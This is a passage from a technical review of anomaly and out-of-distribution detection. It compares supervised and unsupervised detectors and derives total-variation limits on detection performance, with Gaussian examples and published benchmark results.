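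| Endoscopy | 0.401 / 0.403 | 0.829 / 0.822 | 0.834 / 0.844 | 0.873 |

The drop in performance on unseen kinds of anomaly varies greatly between datasets. DRA lost 16 points on fabric and 15 on the Mars photographs, but almost nothing on carpet, and it did slightly better on unseen kinds in the endoscopy images. Ding and colleagues write that earlier supervised methods do worse than KDAD on most of these datasets when the anomalies are unseen, but in their own results DevNet with ten examples did worse than KDAD on only two of the six datasets.

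Later methods have mostly tried to get more variety out of the same few examples. *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that earlier methods generalise badly because they treat all their examples as coming from one distribution. Its method uses the examples to simulate many distributions of anomalies and trains on those. The gains over DRA on unseen kinds of anomaly were small, from 0.733 to 0.747 on fabric and from 0.695 to 0.721 on the Mars photographs. The 2026 method gained much more on both datasets.

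However, these papers compare supervised methods mainly with one another, and KDAD is a weak baseline. On endoscopy images, it ranks anomalies below normal images more than half the time. Yao and colleagues' flow, trained without any anomalies, had an AUROC of 0.998 on the unseen carpet defects and 0.983 on the metal nuts. The 2026 method, trained with ten labelled anomalies, had 0.966 and 0.983. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that a better model of normal data can help more than labelled anomalies.

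Tests in which all the anomalies are of unseen kinds are spreading to other types of data. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses one for three-dimensional industrial data and varies the number of labelled anomalies. For video, *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that large vision-language models, which either need no training for the task or learn it from instructions, are replacing open-set methods.

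### When a few labels beat the best unsupervised detector

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of detectors with and without labels. It tested 30 algorithms on 57 datasets, mostly tables of numbers. Most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one when 1% of the training anomalies were labelled, while most ordinary classifiers needed 10% to do so. At 1%, the median AUROC was 0.756 for the semi-supervised methods and 0.608 for the classifiers.

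Those tests split each dataset at random, so the training and test anomalies were mostly of the same kinds. To find out when labels help, Han and colleagues replaced the real anomalies with artificial ones of four types.

| Type of anomaly | How they made it | Best unsupervised method | Did labels win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | normal clusters with five times the variance | local outlier factor | mostly not |
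| Global | uniform over a range slightly wider than the normal data | nearest neighbours | mostly not |
| Dependency | realistic values for each feature, but without the usual relations between features | nearest neighbours | mostly not |
| Clustered | clusters like the normal ones, moved away from them | one-class support vector machine | yes |

The local outlier factor, which uses no labels, compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. On local anomalies, only one of the methods that use labels outperformed it, and only when more than half the anomalies were labelled.

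The density ratio explains this pattern well. Clustered anomalies resemble the known anomalies at N(3,1) in that a few examples show where the rest will be. The other types are scattered around and among the normal data. A general rule such as "far from its neighbours" covers them all, but a few labels cover only a small part of them and can bias the detector towards that part.

This is weaker evidence for unsupervised detection than it seems, because the best unsupervised method varied with the type of anomaly, and Han and colleagues identified it from the test results. On the real datasets, no unsupervised method was significantly better than all the others. A developer who knows what type of anomaly to expect can do without labels, but that knowledge is itself information about anomalies. The success of labels on clustered anomalies is also not evidence about unseen kinds, because the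 test clusters were the same as the training clusters.

Later results on similar data show that performance depends on the method as well as the type of anomaly. Zhou and colleagues tested detectors on ten image and text datasets with a tenth of the anomalies labelled. Deep SAD averaged an AUROC of 0.654, while DevNet, which repeats its labelled anomalies in training, averaged 0.844. Adding AnoOnly to Deep SAD raised its average to 0.850.

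### Running two detectors side by side

A developer could also leave both detectors as they are and flag any input that either one flags. This helps in the three-Gaussian example, where known anomalies lie around 3 and unseen ones around −3. If each detector has a 5% false-positive rate, together they flag x above 1.645 or below −1.96.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Known anomalies caught | Unseen anomalies caught |
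|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5% | 91% | almost none |
| Unsupervised | 5% | 85% | 85% |
| Either one flags | 7.5% | 91% | 85% |
| Unsupervised, lower threshold | 7.5% | 89% | 89% |
| Either one flags, higher thresholds | 5% | 88% | 81% |

The pair catches 91% of known anomalies and 85% of unseen ones, but it also flags 7.5% of normal inputs. With its threshold lowered to flag the same share of normal inputs, the unsupervised detector alone catches 89% of both kinds. If known and unseen anomalies are equally common, that is slightly better than the pair, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no detector could do better on that mixture at that rate. The pair catches more overall only if known kinds make up more than about 62% of future anomalies. Raising both thresholds until the pair flags 5% of normal inputs gives a similar tradeoff.

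A pair of detectors can do much better than this when the supervised one catches anomalies that the unsupervised one cannot. Suppose the known anomalies cluster tightly around x = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, where normal inputs are also common. An unsupervised detector that flags only extreme values misses almost all of them. A supervised detector can flag a narrow band around 1 and catch about 70% at a 5% false-positive rate. Together they flag 10% of normal inputs and catch 70% of the known anomalies and 85% of the unseen ones at N(−3,1). The unsupervised detector alone, set to flag 10% of normal inputs, catches 91% of the unseen anomalies but still almost none of the known ones.

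A rule that flags whatever either of two detectors flags can never catch fewer anomalies than one of them alone, even if the second flags inputs at random. A claim that a combination catches more anomalies than either of its parts therefore means little unless each part is also tested alone at the combination's false-positive rate. For example, if the jailbreak monitor and the retrained detector each flag 1% of ordinary prompts, the pair could flag up to 2%, and the developer should first check how many anomalies each detector catches alone at the pair's rate.

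## The limit that overlapping distributions set

Combining two detectors doesn't add information to the input. If thick fog turns a German sign and a Chinese sign into the same grey image, any decision about that image is wrong for one of them.

The two distributions overlap at such images. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, by Fang and colleagues, defines overlap as a region of non-zero size where p(x|in) and p(x|out) are both positive. By this definition, N(0,1) and N(10,1) overlap, because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere. Yet a threshold at 5 separates them with fewer than three errors in ten million inputs, so the amount of overlap matters too.

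### Overlap and closeness

The usual measure is the total variation distance, TV. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions with densities, it equals

TV = ½ ∫ |p(x|out) − p(x|in)| dx

TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The area under both density curves is 1 − TV.

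Distributions can be very close without overlapping. Suppose normal inputs take the values 0.000, 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 0.998, and anomalies take the values 0.001, 0.003 and so on up to 0.999, each equally often. The Wasserstein distance between them is only 0.001, because adding 0.001 to every normal value turns one distribution into the other. But no value belongs to both groups, so TV is 1, and a detector that reads the third decimal place makes no mistakes. *Fast Wasserstein rates for estimating probability distributions of probabilistic graphical models* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which each distribution sits on a single point and TV is 1 however close the two different points are. Left-turn and right-turn arrows also look alike without overlapping, since a clear photograph of one is never a photograph of the other.

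Distributions can also be far apart and still overlap. If fog hides a fifth of the anomalies, moving the other four-fifths further from the normal data increases the Wasserstein distance but leaves the overlap unchanged. As *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) explains, total variation distance does not depend on how far probability must move.

### A ceiling for every detector

At any threshold, a detector flags some set of inputs. Its true-positive and false-positive rates are the probabilities that the two distributions give to that set, and these cannot differ by more than TV, so

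true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives this limit for detectors of machine-written text from Le Cam's lemma, a classical result that the false-positive rate and the share of missed anomalies add up to at least 1 − TV. The limit holds however the detector works, so it is the same for supervised and unsupervised detectors.

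The limit also appears on the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) notes that the line of slope 1 that touches the best possible curve from above meets the vertical axis at TV.

Suppose fog turns 20% of normal images and 20% of anomalies into the same kind of grey picture, while all the other images are easy to tell apart. TV is then 0.8. The best detector catches the clear 80% of anomalies with no false alarms. To catch more, it has to flag grey images, which adds equal percentages of normal images and anomalies. At a false-positive rate of 5% it catches 85% of anomalies, and it can catch all of them only by flagging 20% of normal images.

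This detector still has an AUROC of 0.98 because only 4% of pairs contain two grey images, and it ranks half of those correctly by chance. A detector can therefore have a near-perfect AUROC even when some anomalies are indistinguishable from normal data.

Adding up the limit over all false-positive rates gives a limit on the AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The fog example reaches this limit exactly. The table compares the limits with the best achievable results when normal data follows N(0,1).

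| | Anomalies N(3,1) | Anomalies N(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Limit on AUROC | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Best AUROC | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Limit on anomalies caught at 5% false positives | 92% | 43% |
| Most anomalies caught at 5% false positives | 91% | 26% |

The best detector ranks inputs by the density ratio, which here means ranking them by x. For N(1,1), it reaches the TV limit only at a threshold of 0.5, where it flags 69% of anomalies and 31% of normal inputs. At stricter thresholds it falls well short of that limit. Chakraborty and colleagues write that a density-ratio detector attains the AUROC limit for any two distributions, but these Gaussians are a counterexample. For a system that must keep false alarms rare, the achievable performance may be much lower than the TV limit.

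### More data, larger models and other sensors

More training data can bring a detector closer to the ceiling, but neither more data nor a larger model can raise it. The features a network computes are functions of the image, so a threshold on them still selects a set of images. However, a network can lose information, so the errors that Li and colleagues' classifier made on the features of normal images and anomalies may come from overlap that the network itself created.

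A developer with examples of both groups can estimate how much they overlap. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) trains a classifier to tell the groups apart and uses

estimated TV = 1 − 2 × error rate

where the error rate is for equal numbers of each. For N(0,1) and N(1,1) the best classifier is wrong 31% of the time, which gives 0.38. A trained classifier will usually be somewhat worse than the best one, so the estimate tends to make the overlap look larger than it is. The paper proves that for two Gaussians the expected gap shrinks as the sample grows.

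A poor result on known anomalies does not prove that they overlap with normal data, because the classifier may just be bad. If a person can sort the same images correctly, overlap is not the cause.

Taking another measurement changes the detector's input, and therefore the best performance it can achieve. Suppose a system takes several measurements of each object and averages them. Each measurement follows N(0,1) for normal objects and N(1,1) for anomalies.

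| Measurements | TV | Best AUROC | Anomalies caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.38 | 0.76 | 26% |
| Four, independent | 0.68 | 0.92 | 64% |
| Nine, independent | 0.87 | 0.98 | 91% |
| Nine, each pair with correlation 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 38% |

Nine independent measurements make these anomalies as easy to detect as those from N(3,1). Correlated measurements help much less. With a correlation of 0.5, they would catch at most 41% of the anomalies, however many were taken. Video frames from one camera in the same fog are probably strongly correlated. An infrared camera could help more, and so could context, such as a map showing that the car has left Germany.

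Chakraborty and colleagues use the same idea to answer an argument that machine-written text becomes undetectable as its distribution approaches that of human text. If TV is 0.1, a detector's AUROC on a single text is at most about 0.6. But a moderator checking whether an account is a bot can look at many posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV for the whole set approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. The number needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single post, so halving that value requires four times as many posts.

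Pooling inputs works only if somebody knows which ones belong together. If a car passes one foreign sign among hundreds of German ones, pooling them all won't reveal the foreign sign, because the German signs will outweigh it.

### Why overlap makes the frequency of anomalies matter

If normal data and anomalies do not overlap, one rule is perfect however common anomalies are. With overlap, the best rule depends on their share of operational data, π. The overall error rate is

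error = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × (1 − true-positive rate)

The rule that minimises it flags x when π p(x|out) is greater than (1 − π) p(x|in). For normal data from N(0,1) and anomalies from N(1,1), this means flagging x above

0.5 + log[ (1 − π) / π ]

With N(3,1), the threshold is 1.5 plus a third of the same logarithm.

| Anomalies | Share of inputs | Best threshold | Normal inputs flagged | Anomalies caught |
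|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(3,1) | 50% | 1.5 | 6.7% | 93% |
| N(3,1) | 10% | 2.2 | 1.3% | 78% |
| N(3,1) | 1% | 3.0 | 0.12% | 49% |
| N(1,1) | 50% | 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| N(1,1) | 10% | 2.7 | 0.35% | 4.5% |
| N(1,1) | 1% | 5.1 | 0.00002% | 0.002% |

In the last row, the best detector flags almost nothing and catches about one anomaly in 47,000. Its error rate is practically 1%, the same as with no detector. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 would catch 69% of anomalies but raise the error rate to 31%. The AUROC is 0.76 in all three N(1,1) rows, so it does not reflect these detection and error rates.

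Counting errors treats a missed anomaly and a false alarm as equally bad, which is seldom right for a safety system. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold when 1% of inputs are anomalies goes back to 0.5. But the system would flag almost a third of normal inputs, and only about one flag in 45 would be correct. Fixing the false-positive rate at, say, 5% doesn't require knowing π, but whether 5% is sensible still depends on π and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

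Some overlap is harmless. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that a classifier will generally treat identical inputs the same way, wherever they came from. A French stop sign looks like a German one, and a car should stop at both. In the fog example, overlap can cause a mistake because the two signs behind the grey image may require different actions.

### What Fang and colleagues proved

The dependence on frequency is the main idea behind the impossibility theorems of Fang and colleagues, who published the first version in 2022 and added results for the AUROC in 2024. Their learner trains only on normal data, with no labelled or unlabelled anomalies, and has no information about how common anomalies will be.

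The learner chooses a rule h from a set H, such as all the functions that one neural network can represent. If the share of anomalies is α, the expected loss of a rule is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is its loss on normal data and R_out its loss on anomalies. The task is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the smallest loss in H, given enough normal data, for every pair of distributions under consideration and every α. The amount of data needed must not depend on the pair.

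A necessary condition for this is what Fang and colleagues call the linear condition:

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h)

Each minimum is over all rules in H and is strictly an infimum, the value that the best rules approach. The condition means that some rule in H is as good as possible on normal data and also as good as possible on anomalies, or that rules in H come arbitrarily close to this.

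The condition is necessary because the training data do not depend on α, so the learner's choice of rule cannot either. The chosen rule's loss is linear in α. If that loss must be close to the smallest possible loss at every α from 0 to 1, the smallest possible loss must also be linear in α.

For N(0,1) and N(1,1), the smallest possible error rate does not vary linearly with α. It is zero at α = 0, where the best rule flags nothing, and at α = 1, where the best rule flags everything, but it is 31% at α = 0.5.

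Their Lemma 1 generalises this example. Suppose H contains rules with practically no loss on normal data and other rules with practically no loss on anomalies. If any pair under consideration overlaps, and α can take any value, the linear condition fails and the task is not learnable. The proof uses a part of the overlap where both densities exceed some positive number. However a rule classifies an input there, it is wrong for one of the two groups, so its total loss cannot approach zero for any α strictly between 0 and 1.

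The impossibility theorem applies when any pair of distributions is allowed. The task is then not learnable if H contains two rules that disagree about whether to flag some input. The proof uses a pair in which normal data and anomalies both consist entirely of that input.

This standard is so strict that even N(0,1) and N(10,1) fail to meet it, although a fixed threshold at 5 would be practically perfect at any α. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every case, and TV better indicates how much a particular overlap will harm detection. The lemma may also not apply when several normal classes overlap, since then no rule has zero loss on normal data. Fang and colleagues conjecture that the task is learnable in some such cases.

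The AUROC does not depend on α, so the corresponding theorem holds for a different reason. The learner needs one ranking that is the best for all possible anomalies, without knowing which will occur. Suppose all anomalies are identical to one normal input, x, or all are identical to another, x′. The best ranking puts x above x′ in the first case and below it in the second.

Not knowing which anomalies to expect lowers the AUROC more when they overlap more with normal data, as the Gaussians show. If anomalies may come from N(1,1) or N(−1,1), a detector designed for the correct side has an AUROC of 0.76. When the side is unknown and both are equally likely, the best method is to rank inputs by their distance from zero, which gives only 0.64. With N(3,1) and N(−3,1), the AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.97.

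Garov and Chaudhuri note that the argument about α fails if the learner knows the frequency of anomalies in advance. The task can then be learnable despite overlap, but this may be of little use. If the only possible pair of distributions were N(0,1) and N(1,1), and the share of anomalies were known to be 1%, an algorithm could choose the threshold 5.1 without looking at any data. It would meet the definition of learnability but detect almost no anomalies.

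### Failure without any overlap

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that normal data alone are not enough, even when the distributions do not overlap. No algorithm trained only on normal data can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of non-overlapping distributions. This bound is 25% at α = 0.5. At α = 0.01 it is 0.99%, hardly better than the 1% error from flagging nothing.

Their proof spreads nearly all the normal data evenly between 0 and 1, except for a tiny gap, and puts every anomaly at one point inside the gap. The learner has a finite sample, so it will not notice a gap that is small enough. Let λ be its expected error:

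1. Accepting the point where the anomalies lie costs α, so the learner can accept any given point with a probability of at most λ/α.
2. On average it therefore accepts at most a share λ/α of the interval and wrongly flags the rest of the normal data.
3. These false alarms alone give λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which rearranges to λ ≥ α(1 − α).

The result holds even under a weaker standard than the one Fang and colleagues use. Uniform learnability requires a single number of examples that is enough for every distribution under consideration. Non-uniform learnability lets the algorithm keep drawing normal examples until it has enough, which may take a different number for each distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri find that this relaxation often makes the task possible under further assumptions, but all rows of the table assume no overlap.

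| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A gap of known width between normal data and anomalies | yes | if the normal data fit within a known size |
| Either density is smooth, to a known degree | yes | if the normal data fit within a known size |
| Normal data occupy a convex region | not in two or more dimensions | not in two or more dimensions |
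| The same, and normal data have a density | yes | not in two or more dimensions |

A known gap is not enough for uniform learnability because, however many examples a developer plans to collect, the normal data could form more separate clusters than that. Convexity alone is not enough either, because nearly all the normal data might lie on the edge of the region. If the data lie on a circle, joining any finite number of examples gives a polygon inside the circle that misses almost all of the circle itself.

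Fang and colleagues have a related result for neural networks. Without overlap, a suitable network can learn the task uniformly if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take 256 values, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. With finitely many inputs, a learner could memorise the normal ones and flag everything else, but no dataset of photographs is large enough for that.

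### What labelled anomalies change

These theorems do not cover a detector trained on examples of the anomalies it will face. If the labelled examples come from one fixed mixture of normal data and anomalies, the task is ordinary classification. A learner will then come close to the best rule if it has enough examples for the richness of the set of rules it chooses from.

In Garov and Chaudhuri's construction, a single labelled anomaly would solve the problem, because all the anomalies lie at the same point. Labels cannot remove the errors that overlap causes. If inputs come equally often from N(0,1) and N(1,1), a supervised detector can learn the best threshold, 0.5, but will still misclassify about 31% of them.

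The best rule also changes with the share of anomalies. A detector trained on equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs gives the input x = 1 a 62% probability of being an anomaly. On a road where 1% of inputs are anomalies, the correct figure is 1.6%. A developer who knows both shares can easily correct this by dividing the odds of an anomaly by 99.

A change in the anomalies themselves is harder to correct for. The table compares a detector trained on N(1,1) with an unsupervised one that flags inputs far from zero in either direction, both at a 5% false-positive rate.

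| Detector | Known anomalies, N(1,1) | Unseen anomalies, N(−1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 26% | 0.4% |
| Unsupervised | 17% | 17% |

The supervised detector catches 1.5 times as many known anomalies as the other detector. This is a much larger relative gain than for N(3,1), where it caught 91% against 85%. It catches more anomalies overall if known kinds make up more than about 65% of them, compared with 93% for N(3,1) and N(−3,1). In this example, overlap therefore strengthens the case for training on known anomalies, even though it lowers the performance any detector can achieve.

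The developer still has to guess what share of future anomalies will be of unseen kinds, because the training data look the same whether that share is 1% or 50%. The learner therefore cannot use the data to select the rule that suits the actual share. This is Fang and colleagues' straight-line argument, applied to unseen anomalies instead of all anomalies.

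## Anomalies that look normal to the detector

No detector can distinguish two signs that fog has turned into the same grey image. But detectors also miss anomalies that a person would recognise at a glance, because of what they have learned. Training can cause these failures in two ways. Labelled anomalies that resemble normal data can change the anomaly score so much that other anomalies fall below the threshold. A network trained to classify normal data can also lose the information that distinguishes an anomaly, and so give it nearly the same features as normal data.

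### Testing each kind of anomaly separately

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, studied the first problem with six detectors. Two of them, Deep SVDD and an autoencoder, were trained only on normal data. The other four were also trained on labelled anomalies. Of these, Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier are supervised versions of Deep SVDD. Deep SAD pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre of the normal data. The last two are autoencoders trained to reconstruct labelled anomalies badly.

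In each experiment, one class of a dataset was normal and one other class supplied the training anomalies, usually a tenth as many as the normal examples. The researchers then tested every anomalous class separately, with the threshold set to flag 5% of normal inputs. They call the difference that the labels make the relative scoring bias:

relative scoring bias = true-positive rate with labels − true-positive rate without labels

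Both rates are measured at the same false-positive rate and on the same kind of anomaly. In the three-Gaussian example, the bias is +6 percentage points for the known anomalies and −85 for the unseen ones. Ye and colleagues also prove how many test examples it takes to estimate the bias reliably.

One of their datasets contains recordings of a mobile-phone frequency band during normal use and during four kinds of attack, two narrowband and two wideband. The table shows the share of each kind of attack that the detectors caught.

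| Attack | Deep SVDD, no labels | Deep SAD, trained on narrowband attack 1 | Deep SAD, trained on wideband attack 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband 1 | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband 2 | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband 1 | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Wideband 2 | 99% | 38% | 100% |

Without labels, the detector was nearly perfect on wideband attacks and useless on narrowband ones. Training it on examples of one narrowband attack fixed this but made it miss at least half of the wideband attacks. The other three supervised detectors did about as badly, catching between 43% and 54% of wideband attacks. Training on examples of a wideband attack did no harm but hardly helped with narrowband attacks.

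The narrowband attacks resemble normal use more closely than the wideband attacks do. Measured by the ordinary distance between recordings, the first narrowband attack is about 6 from normal use, and the first wideband attack is about 44.

### Shirts and sneakers

The same pattern appears in photographs of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The normal class was tops, and the training anomalies were either shirts, which look much like tops, or sneakers, which do not. In a third set of experiments, Ye and colleagues mixed the two. The table gives the share of each class that the detector caught.

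| Test class | Deep SVDD, no labels | Deep SAD, shirts | Deep SAD, sneakers | Deep SAD, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trouser | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

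Training on shirts made the detector much better at finding pullovers and coats, but much worse at finding boots and sneakers, which look nothing like a top. The average true-positive rate over the eight classes not used in training rose only from 38% to 40%, so a reader who saw only the average might conclude that the labels made almost no difference.

Training on sneakers improved detection of other footwear and bags, and left detection of the remaining classes about the same. Other detectors showed some exceptions. The hypersphere classifier trained on sneakers caught 11% of trousers, compared with 32% for Deep SVDD, although its results for trousers varied a lot between runs.

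Training on a mix of anomalies removed most of the harm. Even when only a tenth of the training anomalies were sneakers and the rest were shirts, Deep SAD caught 87% of boots and 84% of sandals. But in every mixture, all four supervised detectors caught fewer trousers than their unsupervised counterparts did. Ye and colleagues point out that trousers are relatively unlike both shirts and sneakers.

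Results on the third dataset, satellite images of soil and crops, were less consistent. The normal class was very damp grey soil. Training with damp grey soil as the known anomaly raised Deep SAD's detection of red soil from 67% to 92%, but lowered its detection of soil with vegetation stubble from 40% to 19%. Training with red soil as the known anomaly improved detection of all the other classes. The autoencoders worked so badly on this dataset, with or without labels, that their results provide little evidence either way. Ye and colleagues describe the trends as similar across all models and datasets, which is too strong for these autoencoders.

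### How the score shifts

Ye and colleagues think it likely that anomalies close to normal data force larger changes in the score than distant ones do, but they do not test this explanation.

Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers, u and v, which both follow N(0,1) for normal data. An unsupervised detector uses the squared distance from the origin, u² + v². The known anomalies are close to the normal data, with u centred on 2 instead of 0. The unseen anomalies are further away, with v centred on 4. A detector can catch more of the known anomalies by giving more weight to u and, in the extreme case, ignoring v.

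| Score | Normal inputs flagged | Known anomalies caught | Unseen anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 5% | 42% | 96% |
| u² | 5% | 52% | 5% |

The second score catches ten percentage points more of the known anomalies than the first, but is no better than chance on the unseen ones. If u were centred on 6 for the known anomalies, the first score would already catch more than 99.9% of them, so learning to ignore v would barely improve their detection.

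A less extreme change can also hide an anomaly, because the threshold depends on the scores of normal inputs. With the score 10u² + v², normal inputs score higher, so the threshold that flags 5% of them rises from 6.0 to 39.5. An anomaly at u = 0 and v = 4 scores 16 either way, so the detector flags it with the first threshold but accepts it with the second.

### Outliers generated close to normal data

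Other researchers recommend training on anomalies that resemble normal data. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a generative network to produce such images for several datasets. Its loss favours images that are similar to the training images, as measured by the inner layers of a standard vision network, but on which several classifiers confidently disagree. Such disagreement suggests that an image does not belong to any normal class. They then discarded images on which the classifiers disagreed too little or too much. The remaining images often look like patches of familiar objects in a strange order.

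These images were built mainly as a harder test for detectors, but they were also tried as training outliers. The detectors were trained by outlier exposure with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, then tested on anomalies from Tiny ImageNet, which was not used in training. The table gives the AUROC for two classifiers.

| Training outliers | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 0.818 |
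| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.831 | 0.830 |
| Generated, close to normal data | 0.844 | 0.856 |

The generated images also helped detect anomalies very unlike the normal data. With house numbers as the test anomalies, they raised the ResNet-50's AUROC from 0.810 to 0.870, while CIFAR-10 outliers raised it to 0.830. In the clothing experiment, by contrast, shirts lowered the AUROC for boots.

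Part of the conflict may come from how the two teams report their results. Mukhoti and colleagues give one AUROC for all 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and a gain of a few points could hide large losses on some of them. The detectors also differ. Outlier exposure trains a classifier that must still distinguish 100 normal classes, whereas Deep SAD had a single normal class and could discard any feature that didn't separate tops from shirts.

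### Surrounding the normal data or standing on one side

The outliers in the two experiments also differ in variety. Shirts are a single class and probably differ from tops in a few consistent ways. The generated images start from all 100 normal classes and can depart from them in many ways, so they may surround the normal data, while shirts lie on one side of it. If so, closeness is useful when outliers cover every side of the normal data and risky when they cover only one. This is an inference, since neither team varied coverage while keeping closeness fixed. Mukhoti and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the effects of closeness and coverage, because their closest outliers were probably also more varied than house numbers.

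The mixed clothing experiment supports the inference. Adding sneakers gave the detector anomalies in a second direction, and its detection of boots and sandals recovered, but its detection of trousers, which lie in neither direction, did not.

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, come closest to testing it. In their version of the three-Gaussian problem, a detector of illness trained on patients with high blood pressure treats low blood pressure as healthy. Their remedy is to add synthetic anomalies, spread evenly over the whole range of possible inputs. If a share s of the training anomalies is real, and inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the density of the training anomalies becomes

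p(x|out) = s × p(x|known) + (1 − s)

The last term is positive everywhere, so an input can no longer look extremely normal just because it is far from the known anomalies. In the three-Gaussian example, if half the training anomalies come from N(3,1) and the rest are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the best detector at a 5% false-positive rate flags x above 1.72 or below −2.44. It catches 90% of the known anomalies instead of 91%, and 71% of the unseen ones instead of almost none.

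Lau and colleagues tested this on five datasets of network traffic, medical records, manufactured goods and text. For images and text, they used features from pretrained networks, so the synthetic anomalies were random feature vectors, not images of noise. Synthetic anomalies improved a plain binary classifier on 19 of 24 unseen categories. On denial-of-service attacks, the synthetic anomalies raised the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.345 to 0.793, compared with 0.431 for random guessing.

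Deep SAD's score fell from 0.899 to 0.842 on denial-of-service attacks but rose from 0.391 to 0.520 on attempts at remote access. It may have had less to gain because it already has a description of normal data. These mixed results weaken the case for applying the remedy to the clothing experiment, where Deep SAD was one of the detectors that became worse at detecting boots and trousers.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, argue that outliers should be close to normal data and cover its whole boundary. In a three-dimensional example, a generative network produced outliers that were close to the normal points but left much of the boundary uncovered. Their own method makes two kinds of outlier:

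- It uses an autoencoder to estimate the surface on which normal images lie, and moves normal images a short way off that surface.
- It generates images that stay on the surface but lie at the edge of the normal region.

With clothing as normal data and handwritten digits as anomalies, a classifier trained on these outliers had an AUROC of 0.987, while one trained on the generative network's outliers had 0.670. With the digits 0 to 4 as normal data and 5 to 9 as anomalies, the scores were 0.938 and 0.929. Coverage also takes many outliers in high dimensions. A handwritten digit, for example, has 776 independent directions that lead off the surface.

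The two methods differ in more than coverage. Vernekar and colleagues gave their outliers a separate class, while the other method trained the classifier to be unsure about them, and this difference can affect detection even when coverage is the same. An earlier paper by largely the same team, *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019), placed training outliers close to two-dimensional normal data and tested on points spread over a much larger square. A classifier trained to be unsure about the outliers became highly confident about many distant points, while one with a separate outlier class flagged those points. Both worked when the training outliers filled the whole square.

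Yao and colleagues' results for screws showed that the strength of the push on known anomalies also matters, so near-normal examples from one or a few kinds of anomaly are not always harmful. A direct test of the coverage explanation would train the same detector, with the same loss, on two sets of outliers equally close to the normal data, one surrounding it and the other all on one side.

### Features that merge different inputs

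In all these experiments, examples of anomalies shaped the detector. But a detector built on an ordinary classifier can miss obvious anomalies even when no such examples were used, because the classifier learns only what it needs for its own task.

Li and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they used dogs as anomalies, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by features that dogs share, such as fur or legs, so it did not have to learn how cats differ from dogs.

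If φ(x) is the feature vector of an input x, and φ(x) = φ(x′), every score calculated from the features is the same for x and x′. This applies to distance scores, and also to softmax confidence and energy, because the classifier calculates its logits from the features. In terms of total variation distance,

TV( φ(normal), φ(anomalies) ) ≤ TV( normal, anomalies )

The left-hand side limits how well a detector can perform using only the features, and it can be close to 0 even when the right-hand side is 1. In this network, the features of dogs and cats overlapped even though the photographs do not.

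### Why training discards the difference

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that this loss is inevitable when all the normal data come from one domain, such as one type of medical scan. Every image then shares the look of that domain, so the look cannot help separate the classes. The German sign classifier, for example, was trained only on road signs, so it can reach perfect accuracy without representing whether an image shows a sign at all. It may then fail to detect when an image shows no sign.

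The team's later paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), illustrates this with a linear model. In a version with two numbers per input, the first number depends on the class, +1 or −1, and the second is unrelated noise. The model computes features z = Ax and predicts the class from wᵀz by minimising

average of log(1 + exp(−y wᵀAx)) + (λ/2)( ‖w‖² + ‖A‖² )

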